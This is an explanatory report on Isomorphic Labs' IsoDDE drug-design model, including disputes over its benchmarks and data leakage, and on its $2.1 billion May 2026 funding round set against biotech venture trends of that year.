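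Many scientists were impressed anyway. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in a Nature news story that Scientific American reprinted as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was most struck by the results on molecules very different from the training data. James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints that the results had seemed far beyond those of other groups. Neither scientist could check the numbers, since outsiders could not even send the model a protein and see what it predicted, as the blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* pointed out.

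Pat Walters, a longtime computational chemist in the industry, raised a more specific problem. Researchers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. If the two parts overlap, the model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data. Walters said this happens very easily with models of drug activity, and that Isomorphic had not explained how it separated the data. The risk is greatest in the comparison with physics simulations. A machine learning model could have been trained on the many binding measurements that chemists have published, but a simulation isn't trained on such answers, so any overlap would favor IsoDDE.

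Isomorphic reported that its binding predictions were about equally good for molecules with low, medium and high similarity to known ones. This is the right kind of check, and the result is evidence against simple memorization, but outsiders would need the training data to repeat it. Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software, objected that Isomorphic had not given enough detail about the comparison and that readers could easily draw the wrong conclusions. Farid has a commercial reason to object, but he is right that the details matter, since a simulation's accuracy depends on how carefully someone prepares the starting structure.

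The most important detail missing for investors was perhaps the source of the improvement, because it affects how long Isomorphic can stay ahead. Diego del Alamo, a computational biologist at the drug maker Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to obtain private structures from industry, and that nobody outside knew how much they had contributed. If such data explain the results, competitors without them may struggle to catch up. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now runs the company Boltz, doubted that private data had been essential, because his team was making large gains with public data.

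Isomorphic's answers left both possibilities open. Schaarschmidt said the company used public data, synthetic data and sources it would try to license. Max Jaderberg, its president, called its models "profoundly different" from others and said there were no plans to reveal how they worked. He also told Nature that Isomorphic had built other versions of IsoDDE with different data, including some for partners. The models a partner uses may therefore score higher or lower than the published results.

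### The open alternatives

This secrecy was common by 2026. Endpoints listed Chai Discovery, Nabla Bio and Iambic among the companies that kept recent models private. Boltz-2 was the obvious comparison for IsoDDE because anyone could run it. Released in June 2025, it predicted binding strength as well as structure, without slow physical simulations. Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE beat Boltz-2 and every other deep-learning method on all three binding benchmarks.

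Boltz-2 had been out for eight months when Isomorphic published those scores. Corso called the results impressive but told Endpoints that researchers would soon have a much better open model.

Other open projects appeared during the year, including OpenDDE. In July, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compared OpenDDE's model with IsoDDE, but only on contacts between proteins, including antibodies and antigens. OpenDDE's developers cautioned that the comparison was limited because Isomorphic had disclosed so little, and they did not claim to predict how small molecules dock or how tightly they bind. They also found in early tests that success on protein contacts was only weakly related to success on small molecules. If that holds generally, IsoDDE's antibody scores are poor evidence that it can design a pill, and each of its four tasks needs separate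 proof.

Public resources on binding strength also improved. *Ruby* (2026), which presents a newer potency model, cites an open framework for adapting Boltz-2 and the first release from OpenBind, a public collection of structures with matching binding measurements. New measurements of this kind would allow a fair comparison, since no model could have trained on them, but Isomorphic would have to submit predictions from IsoDDE or let someone else run it.

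### From tight binding to a useful drug

Even a fair win in such a contest would not show that a molecule is safe or helps patients. Doctors prescribed thalidomide, for example, as a sedative in the late 1950s, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs because their mothers had taken it. In 2010 researchers identified cereblon as the protein through which the drug did this harm. By then thalidomide had become a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and its effect there also depends on cereblon. The drug sits in the same pocket of the protein in both cases, so even a perfect prediction of how it fits would not have revealed the harm or the benefit. Both depend on which other proteins the cell then destroys.

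Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds* considers the best counterargument, which is that IsoDDE may capture enough of a protein's behavior to help predict whether a drug will work, because it can model proteins that change shape around a drug and find pockets that earlier systems missed. Dubach finds this plausible but unproven. It is most plausible for well-understood targets that chemists have never managed to reach, where the only thing missing might have been a pocket where a drug could bind.

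Isomorphic presents structure prediction as only one part of drug design. In *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, which later invested in the company, Jaderberg said the task would take "half a dozen AlphaFolds", each for a different part of the problem. In April he told WIRED, in *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*, that the company understood much better how its molecules worked and had engineered them accordingly.

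When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the May round, Jaderberg answered doubters more bluntly, saying "Our drug design engine works". He said the engine had reached important milestones in the company's own programs and found viable candidates with unprecedented speed. Viable candidates are a stronger kind of evidence than a benchmark, because choosing one means weighing safety and absorption as well as binding. But Isomorphic decides what counts as viable, and it named none of the candidates.

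In early 2026 Hassabis expected the first clinical trials to begin by the end of that year, apparently a year later than he had said before. He told Endpoints that he had misspoken the first time and had meant that Isomorphic would select its first preclinical candidate. If so, the company was not necessarily behind its own plan, even though trials would begin later than the public had expected.

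### Jaderberg's account of the method

In September 2026, too late for the May investors to see, Jaderberg described more fully how the company uses IsoDDE in an article marking five years since its founding. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarized the article enthusiastically in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！* (2026). A drug designer first specifies the target, how the molecule should change the target's activity, how selective it must be, and how well it should dissolve and pass through cell membranes. AI agents then spend two to four days proposing and improving molecules. They begin by trying many kinds of chemical skeleton, then concentrate on the most promising.

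These goals often conflict. A change that makes a molecule bind more tightly may make it less soluble or more toxic. So the agents look for molecules on the Pareto frontier, where no property can improve without another getting worse, and the designers choose among them.

Jaderberg contrasted this with conventional screening, in which companies test libraries of between 100,000 and a billion compounds. Chemists estimate that about 10⁶⁰ drug-like small molecules are possible, far more than any computer could examine. The agents therefore evaluate a tiny fraction of them, using the models' predictions to guide the search. This works only if the predictions hold for molecules unlike any in the training data, so the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses are very important to the company's argument.

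The main example was a protein that Isomorphic calls only "Target D". The company made some of the designed molecules and measured how strongly they changed the protein's function at different concentrations. They did very well compared with published molecules that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. This test went further than the February benchmarks, since a molecule can bind to a protein without changing what the protein does.

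Comparing days with years is less fair, because the experts' time included making and testing their compounds, while the two to four days cover only the computing. The engine's training data may also have included the molecules it was compared with. 新智元 describes the results as starting points for further development, so chemists still had work to do before any could become a drug.

Jaderberg also reported that Isomorphic had designed molecules that open previously unknown pockets and confirmed their effects in the laboratory. If other laboratories find the same pockets, these would be predictions made in advance, unlike the cereblon example.

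## May 2026: the $2.1 billion round and its rank among private biotech financings

On May 8, three months after Isomorphic published the IsoDDE results, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) reported that the company was in advanced talks to raise more than $2 billion, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. Thrive Capital, which had led the $600 million round a year earlier, would lead again, and Alphabet would take part. Four days later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $2.1 billion Series B.

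### The terms and the stated uses

Alphabet and its venture capital arm, GV, invested again alongside Thrive. The announcement listed MGX of Abu Dhabi, Temasek of Singapore, CapitalG and the UK Sovereign AI Fund as new investors. Isomorphic said it would spend the money on developing and running IsoDDE, moving its drug programs toward human trials, and hiring in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The new staff would include clinical specialists, whom a company needs to run its own trials. Isomorphic did not say how it would divide the money among these uses.

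Isomorphic also left out the valuation, the amount each investor contributed, and any drug or disease it was working on. A company that raises this much usually describes at least its leading drug, according to MedCity News' *This TechBio Startup Just Raised $2B Without Disclosing a Single Detail*, which added that Isomorphic gave no date for reaching the clinic. In *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, Buntz (2026) reported 17 active drug programs in cancer, immunology and cardiovascular disease.

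The round was much larger than those programs would need in the next few years. By Sertkaya and colleagues' average estimates, taking a drug through preclinical testing, Phase 1 and Phase 2 costs about $40 million. Doing this for all 17 programs would cost about $680 million, a third of the round, even if none failed. The real figure would be higher, because the averages are in 2018 dollars and cancer trials are expensive. Even so, the gap suggests that Isomorphic planned to pay for some large Phase 3 trials itself, spend heavily on computing and staff, or both. At Isomorphic's estimated 2024 rate of loss, the money would have lasted more than 20 years.

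With this round, Isomorphic had raised $2.7 billion in outside capital, $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in 2026. Buntz understated the total in May as about $2.6 billion but gave $2.7 billion in August, and later reports that include the November round add it to the same figure.

Neither number shows how much came from outside Alphabet, since nobody has published what Alphabet and its investment funds paid in either round.

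### The investors

Hassabis called the round "a massive vote of confidence" from a diverse group of international investors. The seven investors were geographically diverse, but three were Alphabet itself and two of its funds, GV and CapitalG, the latter of which backs more mature companies. Of the other four, three invest on behalf of governments, which leaves Thrive as the only private firm outside Alphabet. None of the seven is a traditional biotech investor, as MedCity News pointed out, so the round lacked the kind of backer most used to checking a drug company's science.

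Thrive mainly invests in internet and software companies, though it has also backed OpenEvidence, an AI search engine that answers doctors' medical questions. Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, said the firm's conviction had deepened over the past year. As a shareholder since 2025, Thrive had presumably seen more of Isomorphic's work than the public had, so its second investment was better informed than its first. But it also had more reason to favor a high price, which would raise the paper value of its existing stake. MGX and Temasek had no earlier stake, so their decisions to invest would be better evidence that the price was reasonable if the price were public.

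Alphabet is both Isomorphic's majority owner and an investor in the round. It still controlled at least 75% of the company's shares and votes in August, according to *The 50 best-funded biotech companies of 2026* (Buntz, 2026). As the owner, Alphabet benefits from a high share price because Isomorphic gives up fewer shares for the same cash, though as a buyer it would prefer a low one. With a stake this large, these interests largely cancel out, and most of what Alphabet pays stays within the group. Its participation shows that it wanted to keep funding the work and keep control, but is weak evidence of what the shares were worth. Outside investors help pay for the research, while Alphabet keeps most of any eventual profit. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, was more cautious than Hassabis and spoke of the technology's "early promise".

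The 75% figure also implies a minimum valuation. If Alphabet owns at least three-quarters of the company, everyone else owns at most a quarter, so the company must be worth at least four times what the others paid in May. If they supplied half of the $2.1 billion, the post-money valuation was at least $4.2 billion, and if they supplied nearly all of it, at least about $8.4 billion. The real valuation could be far higher. The calculation assumes that the investors bought shares in the company the 75% refers to, which may not be the case because Isomorphic has a holding company above it.

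MGX is a state-backed firm that concentrates on technology, as Maceda notes. Temasek belongs to the government of Singapore and invests in many industries. The announcement doesn't quote either of them on why they invested. One reason may be that they can wait longer for a return. Venture funds usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years, which is hardly enough for a drug that has yet to start human trials, while state investors rarely have such a deadline. They also had few other ways to invest in Hassabis's drug work, since a share in Alphabet is mostly a share in Google's advertising and cloud businesses.

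### Why a British state fund took part

The UK Sovereign AI Fund was only a month old. The government set it up with £500 million ($675 million) to encourage home-grown innovation and support national security, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) justifies the fund on the grounds that successful British technology companies have too often had to raise capital abroad.

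Isomorphic was the third start-up in which the fund bought shares. The UK government's press release, *Government’s Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, says the fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million but does not disclose individual amounts because they are commercially sensitive. A £10 million investment would have been about 0.6% of the round, and the entire fund would have covered less than a third.

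The fund also offered help that other investors could not. Sovereign AI (2026) promised Isomorphic access to Britain's largest AI supercomputers, visas, and other state support. The visas could easily be worth more than £10 million to Isomorphic, which recruits scarce researchers from around the world. The supercomputers are probably less important, because Isomorphic's parent runs some of the world's largest data centers.

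In return, the government could associate itself with Britain's best-known AI scientist and a company that might create jobs. Joséphine Kant, the fund's head of ventures, called Isomorphic one of the most consequential companies in the world and stressed that it was "being built in Britain".

The choice was still odd. The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* highlights the mismatch. An American company controls Isomorphic, and nearly all the named investors are foreign, so the deal did not reduce British companies' dependence on foreign capital. A stake of this size also would not let the government stop Isomorphic from moving its research elsewhere. The better argument for the investment is that the fund also aims to persuade AI companies to grow in Britain, and practical help may do that more effectively than money.

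The stake also created a conflict of interest. In its evidence to Parliament, Isomorphic asked for better access to patient data, much of which the National Health Service holds. The government decides on such requests, and it now owns part of a company making one. Its stake is too small for it to gain much financially from granting the request, but ministers who have publicly praised the investment may find it harder to refuse.

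### The ranking

In May 2026, PitchBook analyst Ben Zercher told BioSpace that Isomorphic's round was the second-largest biotech round of all time, behind Altos Labs. BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) gave it the same rank that month, based on BioCentury's own records of venture rounds. For the lower places, Landenberger's *Xaira launches with $1B+ for AI drug development* (2024) used BioWorld's records to compare three financings of about $1 billion. The table shows the ranking as of May 2026.

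| Company | Announced | Amount | Purpose | Stage at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altos Labs | January 2022 | $3 billion | Launch of a company that aims to reverse disease by rejuvenating cells | No named drug |
| Isomorphic Labs | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Series B for AI drug design and the approach to human trials | No named drug |
| Roivant Sciences | August 2017 | $1.1 billion | Development of drugs that other companies had set aside | Several drugs in human trials |
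| Xaira Therapeutics | April 2024 | More than $1 billion | Launch of a company that designs antibodies and other proteins with AI | No named drug |
| Galderma | June 2023 | $1 billion | Private share sale by an established skin-care company | Products on the market |

On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a $5 billion round, which moved the May round to third place.

Isomorphic's round was closer in size to the one ranked above it than to the one below. It was almost twice as large as Roivant's and nearly five times as large as the next biggest round of the first half of 2026, the $435 million that BioSpace lists for NewLimit, a Californian company working on aging. It was more than three times the size of the largest stock market listing in biopharma history, in which Parabilis Medicines raised $670 million in June 2026.

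Xaira's work is the closest match to Isomorphic's. It started with protein and antibody design models from the University of Washington laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind. But Xaira's backers were very different from Isomorphic's. Its lead investors, Arch Venture Partners and Foresite Capital, specialize in life sciences and health care. Its chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, is a former chief scientific officer of Genentech, and Medical Design Sourcing lists a former FDA commissioner and a former head of Johnson & Johnson among its directors. So specialists had already been willing to put $1 billion into an AI drug company before it had a drug, at least when experienced drug developers were running it. They had not become enthusiastic about the whole field. Buntz (2024) pointed out that Xaira appeared in the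 same week that BenevolentAI said it would cut 30% of its staff.

The order in the table depends partly on whether committed money counts as raised. BioWorld reported that Altos launched with $3 billion in "committed funding", and BioCentury's *Venture report* (2024) likewise called Xaira's $1 billion a commitment. Investors who commit money promise to pay it later, often in installments and sometimes only if the company meets agreed goals. Isomorphic said that it had raised $2.1 billion, but did not say whether the investors paid it all at once. If Isomorphic received the full amount and Altos received less than $2.1 billion, Isomorphic's round would have been the largest in cash, but nobody has published the payments.

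Altos and Xaira also announced their sums at launch, and a launch total can combine several earlier, undisclosed investments. Among companies that had already raised outside money, Isomorphic's round was the largest on record. Inflation affects the ranking less. US consumer prices rose by roughly a sixth between January 2022 and May 2026, so Altos's $3 billion would be about $3.5 billion in 2026 money. Roivant's $1.1 billion would be about $1.5 billion, still well below Isomorphic's round.

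The definition of a biotech company affects the ranking more. In August Buntz ranked the best-funded private biotechs that had announced a financing in 2026, and left out Isomorphic because a company that Alphabet controls is not an independent start-up. Rakuten Medical, a cancer company, ranked first, having raised $809 million over its whole history, less than a third of Isomorphic's total. Leaving Isomorphic out is reasonable if the ranking is meant to show how easily start-ups can raise money, because Rakuten Medical could not ask a parent with Alphabet's resources to make up a shortfall.

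The round would have looked much less unusual to investors used to technology financings than to a biotech fund. When Xaira launched, Buntz surveyed the previous year's largest financings in all industries, which included $6.4 billion for Vantage Data Centers and $1.3 billion for the start-up Inflection AI.

### What Altos Labs has produced since 2022

Altos is the obvious precedent for a company that raised billions without describing a drug. It works on cellular reprogramming, which grew out of Shinya Yamanaka's discovery, published in 2006, that four genes can turn an ordinary skin cell back into something close to an embryonic stem cell. A complete reset would be dangerous in the body, because a liver cell, for example, would stop doing its work and might form a tumor. Altos and its competitors want to stop partway, so that the cell becomes younger but keeps its function.

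Altos Labs started with unusual resources. Hal Barron, previously chief scientific officer at the British drug maker GSK, became its chief executive. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos reportedly supplied part of the money, according to National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). Altos offered well-known academics million-dollar salaries, according to a New York Times Magazine article excerpted in Fight Aging!'s *Partial Reprogramming Concern Altos Labs is Becoming Less Stealthy* (2026).

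More than four years later, Altos had still not disclosed a molecule or a clinical program, Zercher told MedCity News in May 2026. Zercher thought both companies had revealed much less than biotechs normally do when they raise large sums, but that Altos had given outsiders a better sense of its preclinical direction than Isomorphic had, by pointing to published research that supported its idea. This is a little hard on Isomorphic, which had published the IsoDDE benchmarks in February, though those results describe the tool and give almost no indication of which diseases Isomorphic expects to treat with it.

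In April 2026, BioCentury's *Science Spotlight* (2026) described a study by Altos and Baylor College of Medicine in mice with a mutation linked to intellectual disability in people. The researchers found that a stress response that stayed switched on in the animals' cells disrupted protein production and damaged long-term memory. A drug that turned the response off might therefore help, so Altos has a possible target but not yet a treatment.

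The Lifespan Research Institute quotes an account from Altos in which mice that received repeated rejuvenation treatment lived about 25% longer. The speaker expected to know in great detail by the end of that summer why about a thousand mice had died. The institute says no results from such an experiment have been published.

In August 2025 Altos hired Joan Mannick as chief medical officer and head of product development, which some observers took as a sign that trials were near. Mannick had worked at resTORbio, a company that tried to improve the immune systems of older people. Longevity.Technology's *Is Altos Labs gearing up for clinical trials?* quotes an interview in which she said the measures of success chosen for resTORbio's trial "weren't optimal". Altos will also find it difficult to choose measures, since regulators have no established way to test whether a drug makes an organ younger.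 According to the New York Times Magazine article, Altos is working on the kidney, the heart and the liver.

Fight Aging!, a website that supports research into longer lives, suggests that Altos may be under pressure to show results, and that people who remember Calico may fear another large sum is being wasted. Google set up Calico in 2013 to study aging, so Alphabet has experience of funding ambitious biology for many years. The website admits that this is speculation and that a drug normally takes 15 years to go from the first research to approval. By that standard, neither Altos nor Isomorphic was late in May 2026.

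Altos is an imperfect guide to Isomorphic's prospects. It has to invent a new kind of treatment, whereas Isomorphic mostly designs familiar kinds of drug, which regulators know how to assess. Isomorphic also has partners that can test its molecules and decide whether to continue. Investors are still interested in reprogramming despite Altos's slow progress. NewLimit's June round valued it at $3.1 billion, although its first drug will not enter human trials until 2027, according to Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment* (2026).

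Life Biosciences, a much smaller competitor of Altos, was the first company to test reprogramming in people. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected its treatment, ER-100, into the eye of a man with advanced glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. The trial will eventually include 12 glaucoma patients and is primarily a test of safety. Life Biosciences had raised at least $238 million by August, according to Buntz, or about 8% of what Altos had at launch. It started with one disease in a small, enclosed organ, which is easier than starting with the heart or the liver, and Altos may be attempting something more valuable. ER-100 may still fail.

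## May to July 2026: proof of plentiful capital, or an exception?

In May, some commentators took Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round as evidence that investors would now fund AI drug development in general, while others thought hardly any other company could have raised that much. In July, several organizations published investment totals for the first half of 2026, which allow a comparison with the rest of the market.

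### Interpretations of the round

Fierce Biotech's *Alphabet's AI biotech Isomorphic Labs bags $2.1B series B* presented the round as more proof that large sums were available for AI drug development. The health-data firm Galen Growth went further, calling it a signal that investors now believed AI could industrialize drug discovery as well as assist it.

Sharad Chandra Vinayak of the research firm DelveInsight gave BioSpace a fuller version of this view. He said that investors in the first half of the year had preferred platforms to companies with a single drug, and that Isomorphic was the best example. He thought they increasingly believed that AI could make research more productive, shorten development and raise the odds of success. If so, other companies with AI platforms should benefit too. PitchBook's *药物研发中的人工智能* (2025), a report on AI in drug development, provides some earlier support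 for this. It found that AI-native biotech companies had raised money in 2024 at nearly twice the valuation of others.

The same report shows how unusual Isomorphic's $2.1 billion round was. AI drug development had attracted $3.2 billion in 135 deals over 12 months, an average of about $24 million per deal. Isomorphic's single round was equal to about two-thirds of that total.

PitchBook's own biotech analyst, Ben Zercher, disagreed with Vinayak. He told BioSpace that AI drug companies had been under pressure for two years to replace "platform promises" with "clinical specificity", meaning particular drugs with a path through trials. He thought Isomorphic escaped this pressure because it had Alphabet's backing and a "DeepMind halo", the prestige of the laboratory that made AlphaFold. On this view, a company with an equally good platform but no such connection would still have to show investors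 a drug.

Mike Nelson, a partner at the law firm Cooley, described the wider market to BioSpace as a "selective recovery". Later-stage rounds raised $4.5 billion across 51 deals in the first quarter, the highest first-quarter value in recent years, while the number of early-stage rounds was on track for its lowest annual total since before the pandemic.

Robert Stanislaro of FTI Consulting, speaking about the industry generally and not about Isomorphic, said investors would still write early checks if the science was unusually strong, the other investors were of high quality or an important result was near. His remark suggests a more favorable explanation than a halo effect. Isomorphic had published benchmark results that impressed independent scientists, so its investors may have decided that it met a normal standard. The two explanations are hard to separate because AlphaFold is the source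 of both the company's prestige and much of its scientific lead.

Zercher also distinguished technology investors from biotech funds. "Rounds like these give tech capital a place to go in biotech", he said, while the rest of the industry concentrates on getting drugs to patients. He called this "probably a healthy split". He told MedCity News that the specialist funds that stayed out of Isomorphic can spend their money on other companies and will lose nothing if it fails. BioPharma Dive (2026) found a similar pattern in the two largest rounds of the half-year, Isomorphic's and NewLimit's, with technology investors such as Google, Kleiner Perkins and Thrive supplying most of the money for both.

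Biotech receives a small share of all venture capital. Axios (2026) reported that US companies in all industries raised $412.7 billion in venture capital between January and June, more than in any previous full year. Seven rounds in the second quarter were for $1 billion or more. J.P. Morgan's total for private biopharma companies worldwide, $16.3 billion, is about 4% of the American figure. A small shift in where technology investors put their money can therefore change biotech's totals substantially, even if the funds that normally finance drug development invest as they did before.

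The split also has drawbacks. Zercher acknowledged the loss of specialist scrutiny. Other AI biotechs also need stronger evidence to raise money, which he considered a good thing. But this puts a founder with results like Isomorphic's and no famous parent company at a disadvantage, because they have to show more evidence and still raise less money.

### Raising $2.1 billion without naming a drug

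The higher bar makes Isomorphic's silence about its drugs more striking. When a company names a drug and the disease it treats, outsiders can look up how often drugs for that disease succeed, whether a competitor is ahead and how long the trials are likely to take. Without those details, they can judge only the company's AI tool. MedCity News criticized the lack of detail and added that other companies also use AI to find molecules that bind to a target and places where a drug could attach. A general description of Isomorphic's method therefore did little to set it apart.

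Hassabis answered in Isomorphic Labs' announcement that the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound" and that the task now was to scale it up. The company also presented its partnerships with Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson as validation. The partners know things that outsiders don't, and Novartis had expanded its partnership. But "fundamentally sound" was a strong claim in May, when no patient had taken one of the company's molecules.

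Krishna Yeshwant of GV was more cautious, saying that the approach could create medicines that are "better understood earlier in the process". If he is right, fewer of Isomorphic's drugs should fail in human trials because of problems that computer models or lab tests could have revealed beforehand.

A company may also have good reasons to say nothing. Naming a target early helps competitors, and a company that wants to make many drugs does not want investors to judge it by just one. But these reasons don't help an outsider tell Isomorphic apart from the platform companies of 2021.

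The secrecy also limits what anyone can infer about the market. Unpublished results or the company's reputation may have persuaded the investors, but no competitor has either, so the deal doesn't show that they would fund another AI drug company on similar terms. By the time of its November round, Isomorphic Labs was reporting positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but had not yet started clinical trials.

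### First-half totals with and without Isomorphic

Fundraising by other companies is a better test of whether capital was plentiful. BioPharma Dive (2026) counted at least 68 companies that together raised more than $9.1 billion between January and June, the highest first-half total since the start of 2022. It tracks only companies backed by 26 active venture firms, so its sample leans toward better-funded companies. Rounds of $100 million or more supplied 76% of the money.

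BioPharma Dive warned that Isomorphic's round had inflated the tally. The other 67 or more companies raised about $7.0 billion, and excluding Isomorphic lowers the share from megarounds to about 69%. That is still very concentrated, but so is American venture capital as a whole, where Axios put the megaround share at over 81%.

J.P. Morgan has a longer, worldwide series, whose 2026 total appears to exclude Isomorphic. Its quarterly figures add up to first-half totals of $24.8 billion in 2021, $17.6 billion in 2022, $12.1 billion in 2023, $13.7 billion in 2024, $13.8 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in 2026. First-half funding therefore grew by 18% from 2025 to 2026 even without the largest round, but was still a third below its 2021 peak.

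Worldwide totals can also be worked out from two BioCentury articles. *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026) found 366 rounds with disclosed amounts. Fourteen of them, each above $200 million, raised $6.1 billion, or nearly a third of the total, so the total must have been about $19 billion. Isomorphic's round must be one of the 14, because the next-largest on BioSpace's list was $435 million, and without Isomorphic all 14 would have had to be about that large to reach $6.1 billion. *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) put the growth in total venture funding at 22%, which implies about $15.5 billion for the first half of 2025.

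BiopharmIQ's *H1 2026 Private Bio/Pharma Funding* (2026) also reports 366 financings, but the match is a coincidence because its count includes grants and rounds of undisclosed size. Its $20.3 billion total presumably includes Isomorphic.

The table compares the three counts. The last column excludes Isomorphic's $2.1 billion and the $600 million it raised in March 2025. J.P. Morgan may not have counted the 2025 round, in which case there is nothing to subtract for it and growth is 18% rather than 23%.

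| Source | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026 without Isomorphic | Change without Isomorphic in either year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | $13.8 billion | $16.3 billion | $16.3 billion | +18% to +23% |
| BioCentury | about $15.5 billion | about $19 billion | about $17 billion | about +13% |
| BiopharmIQ | $19.7 billion | $20.3 billion | $18.2 billion | −5% |

BiopharmIQ is the outlier, reporting that the number of financings fell by 32% in a year, whereas BioCentury's count of rounds fell only from 371 to 366. A gap that wide probably reflects differences in how the two collect their data more than changes in the market.

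Late announcements also make the newest figures look too low. BioCentury's *Biotech venture financing slowed in 1H25* (2025) originally reported $12.7 billion for the first half of 2025, nearly $3 billion less than BioCentury's later growth rate implies. The 2026 totals will probably rise too, so modest growth outside Isomorphic is more likely. That growth also continued into the autumn. J.P. Morgan reported $23.9 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 17% more than the total of its earlier quarterly figures for the same months of 2025.

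Growth in the very large rounds is less certain. Orelli (2026) reported in *Large VC financings improve in H1 2026* that rounds above $100 million raised more than $7.5 billion, up 23%. If both years' totals include Isomorphic's rounds, the amount raised by the other large rounds was roughly flat, at about $5.5 billion in 2025 and $5.4 billion in 2026.

The recovery also had causes that have little to do with AI. Venture funds invest more readily when they can sell what they already own, and BioPharma Dive counted 13 stock market listings that raised $4.5 billion and 38 acquisitions, the sector's fastest pace in at least seven years. Buyers paid $1 billion or more in almost two-thirds of the acquisitions. Orrick's *Q3 2026 Life Sciences Snapshot* (2026), which covers only the United States and so excludes Isomorphic, described a market that had "moved past hesitation" after four years of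 falling deal numbers. Orrick is a law firm that advises founders on raising money, and its definition of life sciences includes more than drug companies, but its data show the same trend as J.P. Morgan's and BioCentury's.

### Britain without its largest round

Isomorphic's round affected the British figures most. According to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026), the BioIndustry Association (BIA), the trade body for British biotech, counted £2.05 billion of venture investment in the second quarter, of which Isomorphic raised £1.55 billion. Other British companies raised £498 million. Excluding Isomorphic, the British share of European venture funding for the quarter falls from 61% to less than 30%.

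The BIA insisted that "the underlying market recovery remains real", according to pharmaphorum's *UK biotech venture investment remains buoyant in Q2* (2026), and pointed out that £498 million was nearly double the £279 million of a year earlier. But pharmaphorum's *UK biotech investment "holding firm", says BIA* (2025) reported a BIA figure of £344 million for that earlier quarter, possibly on a wider definition. Measured against that figure, the increase is 45%.

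Comparing half-years is fairer because a single deal distorts them less. British companies raised £2.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up from £1.23 billion in the first half of 2025. Isomorphic accounted for £1.55 billion of the 2026 total and £449 million of the 2025 total. Without it, funding rose by about a third, from about £780 million to about £1.05 billion, so the BIA was right that there was a recovery.

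Its other claims are weaker. In UKTN's *UK biotech venture investment reaches five-year high at over £2bn in Q2* (2026), Chris Molloy, the BIA's chief executive, called the quarter the strongest in five years for British life sciences venture funding. That was true only because of Isomorphic. Without its round, the total was £498 million, well below the £881 million of early 2025.

The BIA also said in its report that, apart from the megadeal, funding had become "increasingly balanced" (quoted in Fierce Biotech, 2026). The rounds listed by European Biotechnology suggest otherwise. Three companies raised £188 million of the £190 million in Series A funding, and one raised £163 million of the £225 million in later rounds. The better evidence for balance is in the middle of the market, where 12 companies raised between £10 million and £25 million in six months, twice as many as in all of 2025.

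### AI companies among the largest rounds

General growth in biotech funding does not show that AI companies shared in it. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026), which uses a $200 million threshold for megarounds, reports that seven of the 14 companies above it were AI companies, though they made up only about 24% of financings.

If that 24% applies to all 366 rounds, about 88 went to AI companies and 278 to others. AI companies were then about three times as likely as other biotechs to raise more than $200 million (8% versus 2.5%). Leaving out Isomorphic lowers the AI figure only to about 7%, because six other AI companies also raised more than $200 million. This is the best evidence in the first-half figures that Isomorphic was not a complete exception.

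The numbers are small, however, and depend on which companies count as AI companies. If two of the six belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall from nearly three to about one and a half. BioCentury included any company that described AI or machine learning as a core part of its strategy. Such a definition can include companies whose investors are mainly paying for a drug. Parabilis, for example, designs its molecules partly with AI, but it raised $305 million to take a cancer drug toward the trials it needs for approval.

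BioCentury also found that the median AI company raised less than the median company without AI. Investors put large sums into a few AI companies and much less into the rest. If they had believed that AI would improve drug development across the board, they would presumably have invested more in ordinary AI companies too.

J.P. Morgan's data by stage of development offer another check on Vinayak's claim that investors preferred platforms. The median round for companies still working on a platform or discovery fell from $37 million in 2025 to $22 million in the first half of 2026, while the median for companies in Phase 2 rose from $51 million to $63 million. A general preference for platforms should have increased the median for the earlier-stage group, although some platform companies can raise enormous sums without affecting it.

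BioPharma Dive likewise found that 42 venture rounds, about two-thirds of its total, went to companies with a drug already in human testing, though a third still went to companies without one. Doreen Levine of the accounting firm Ernst & Young told BioPharma Dive that there could be an appetite for "the right platform or asset" with the right managers, but that investors were being very judicious. Her account fits the first half of 2026 better than the view that investors were abandoning platforms or rushing to fund them.

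### The fall in seed and Series A funding

New companies found it hardest to raise money. BioCentury counted $4.4 billion in seed and Series A rounds in the first half of 2026, 15% less than a year earlier and 47% less than in the first half of 2021. The number of rounds was the lowest for any first half in a decade. BiopharmIQ, which also counts pre-seed rounds, found a steeper fall, from $5.4 billion to just under $4.0 billion. In J.P. Morgan's data, Series B and later rounds accounted for 71% of the money, up from 62% in 2025.

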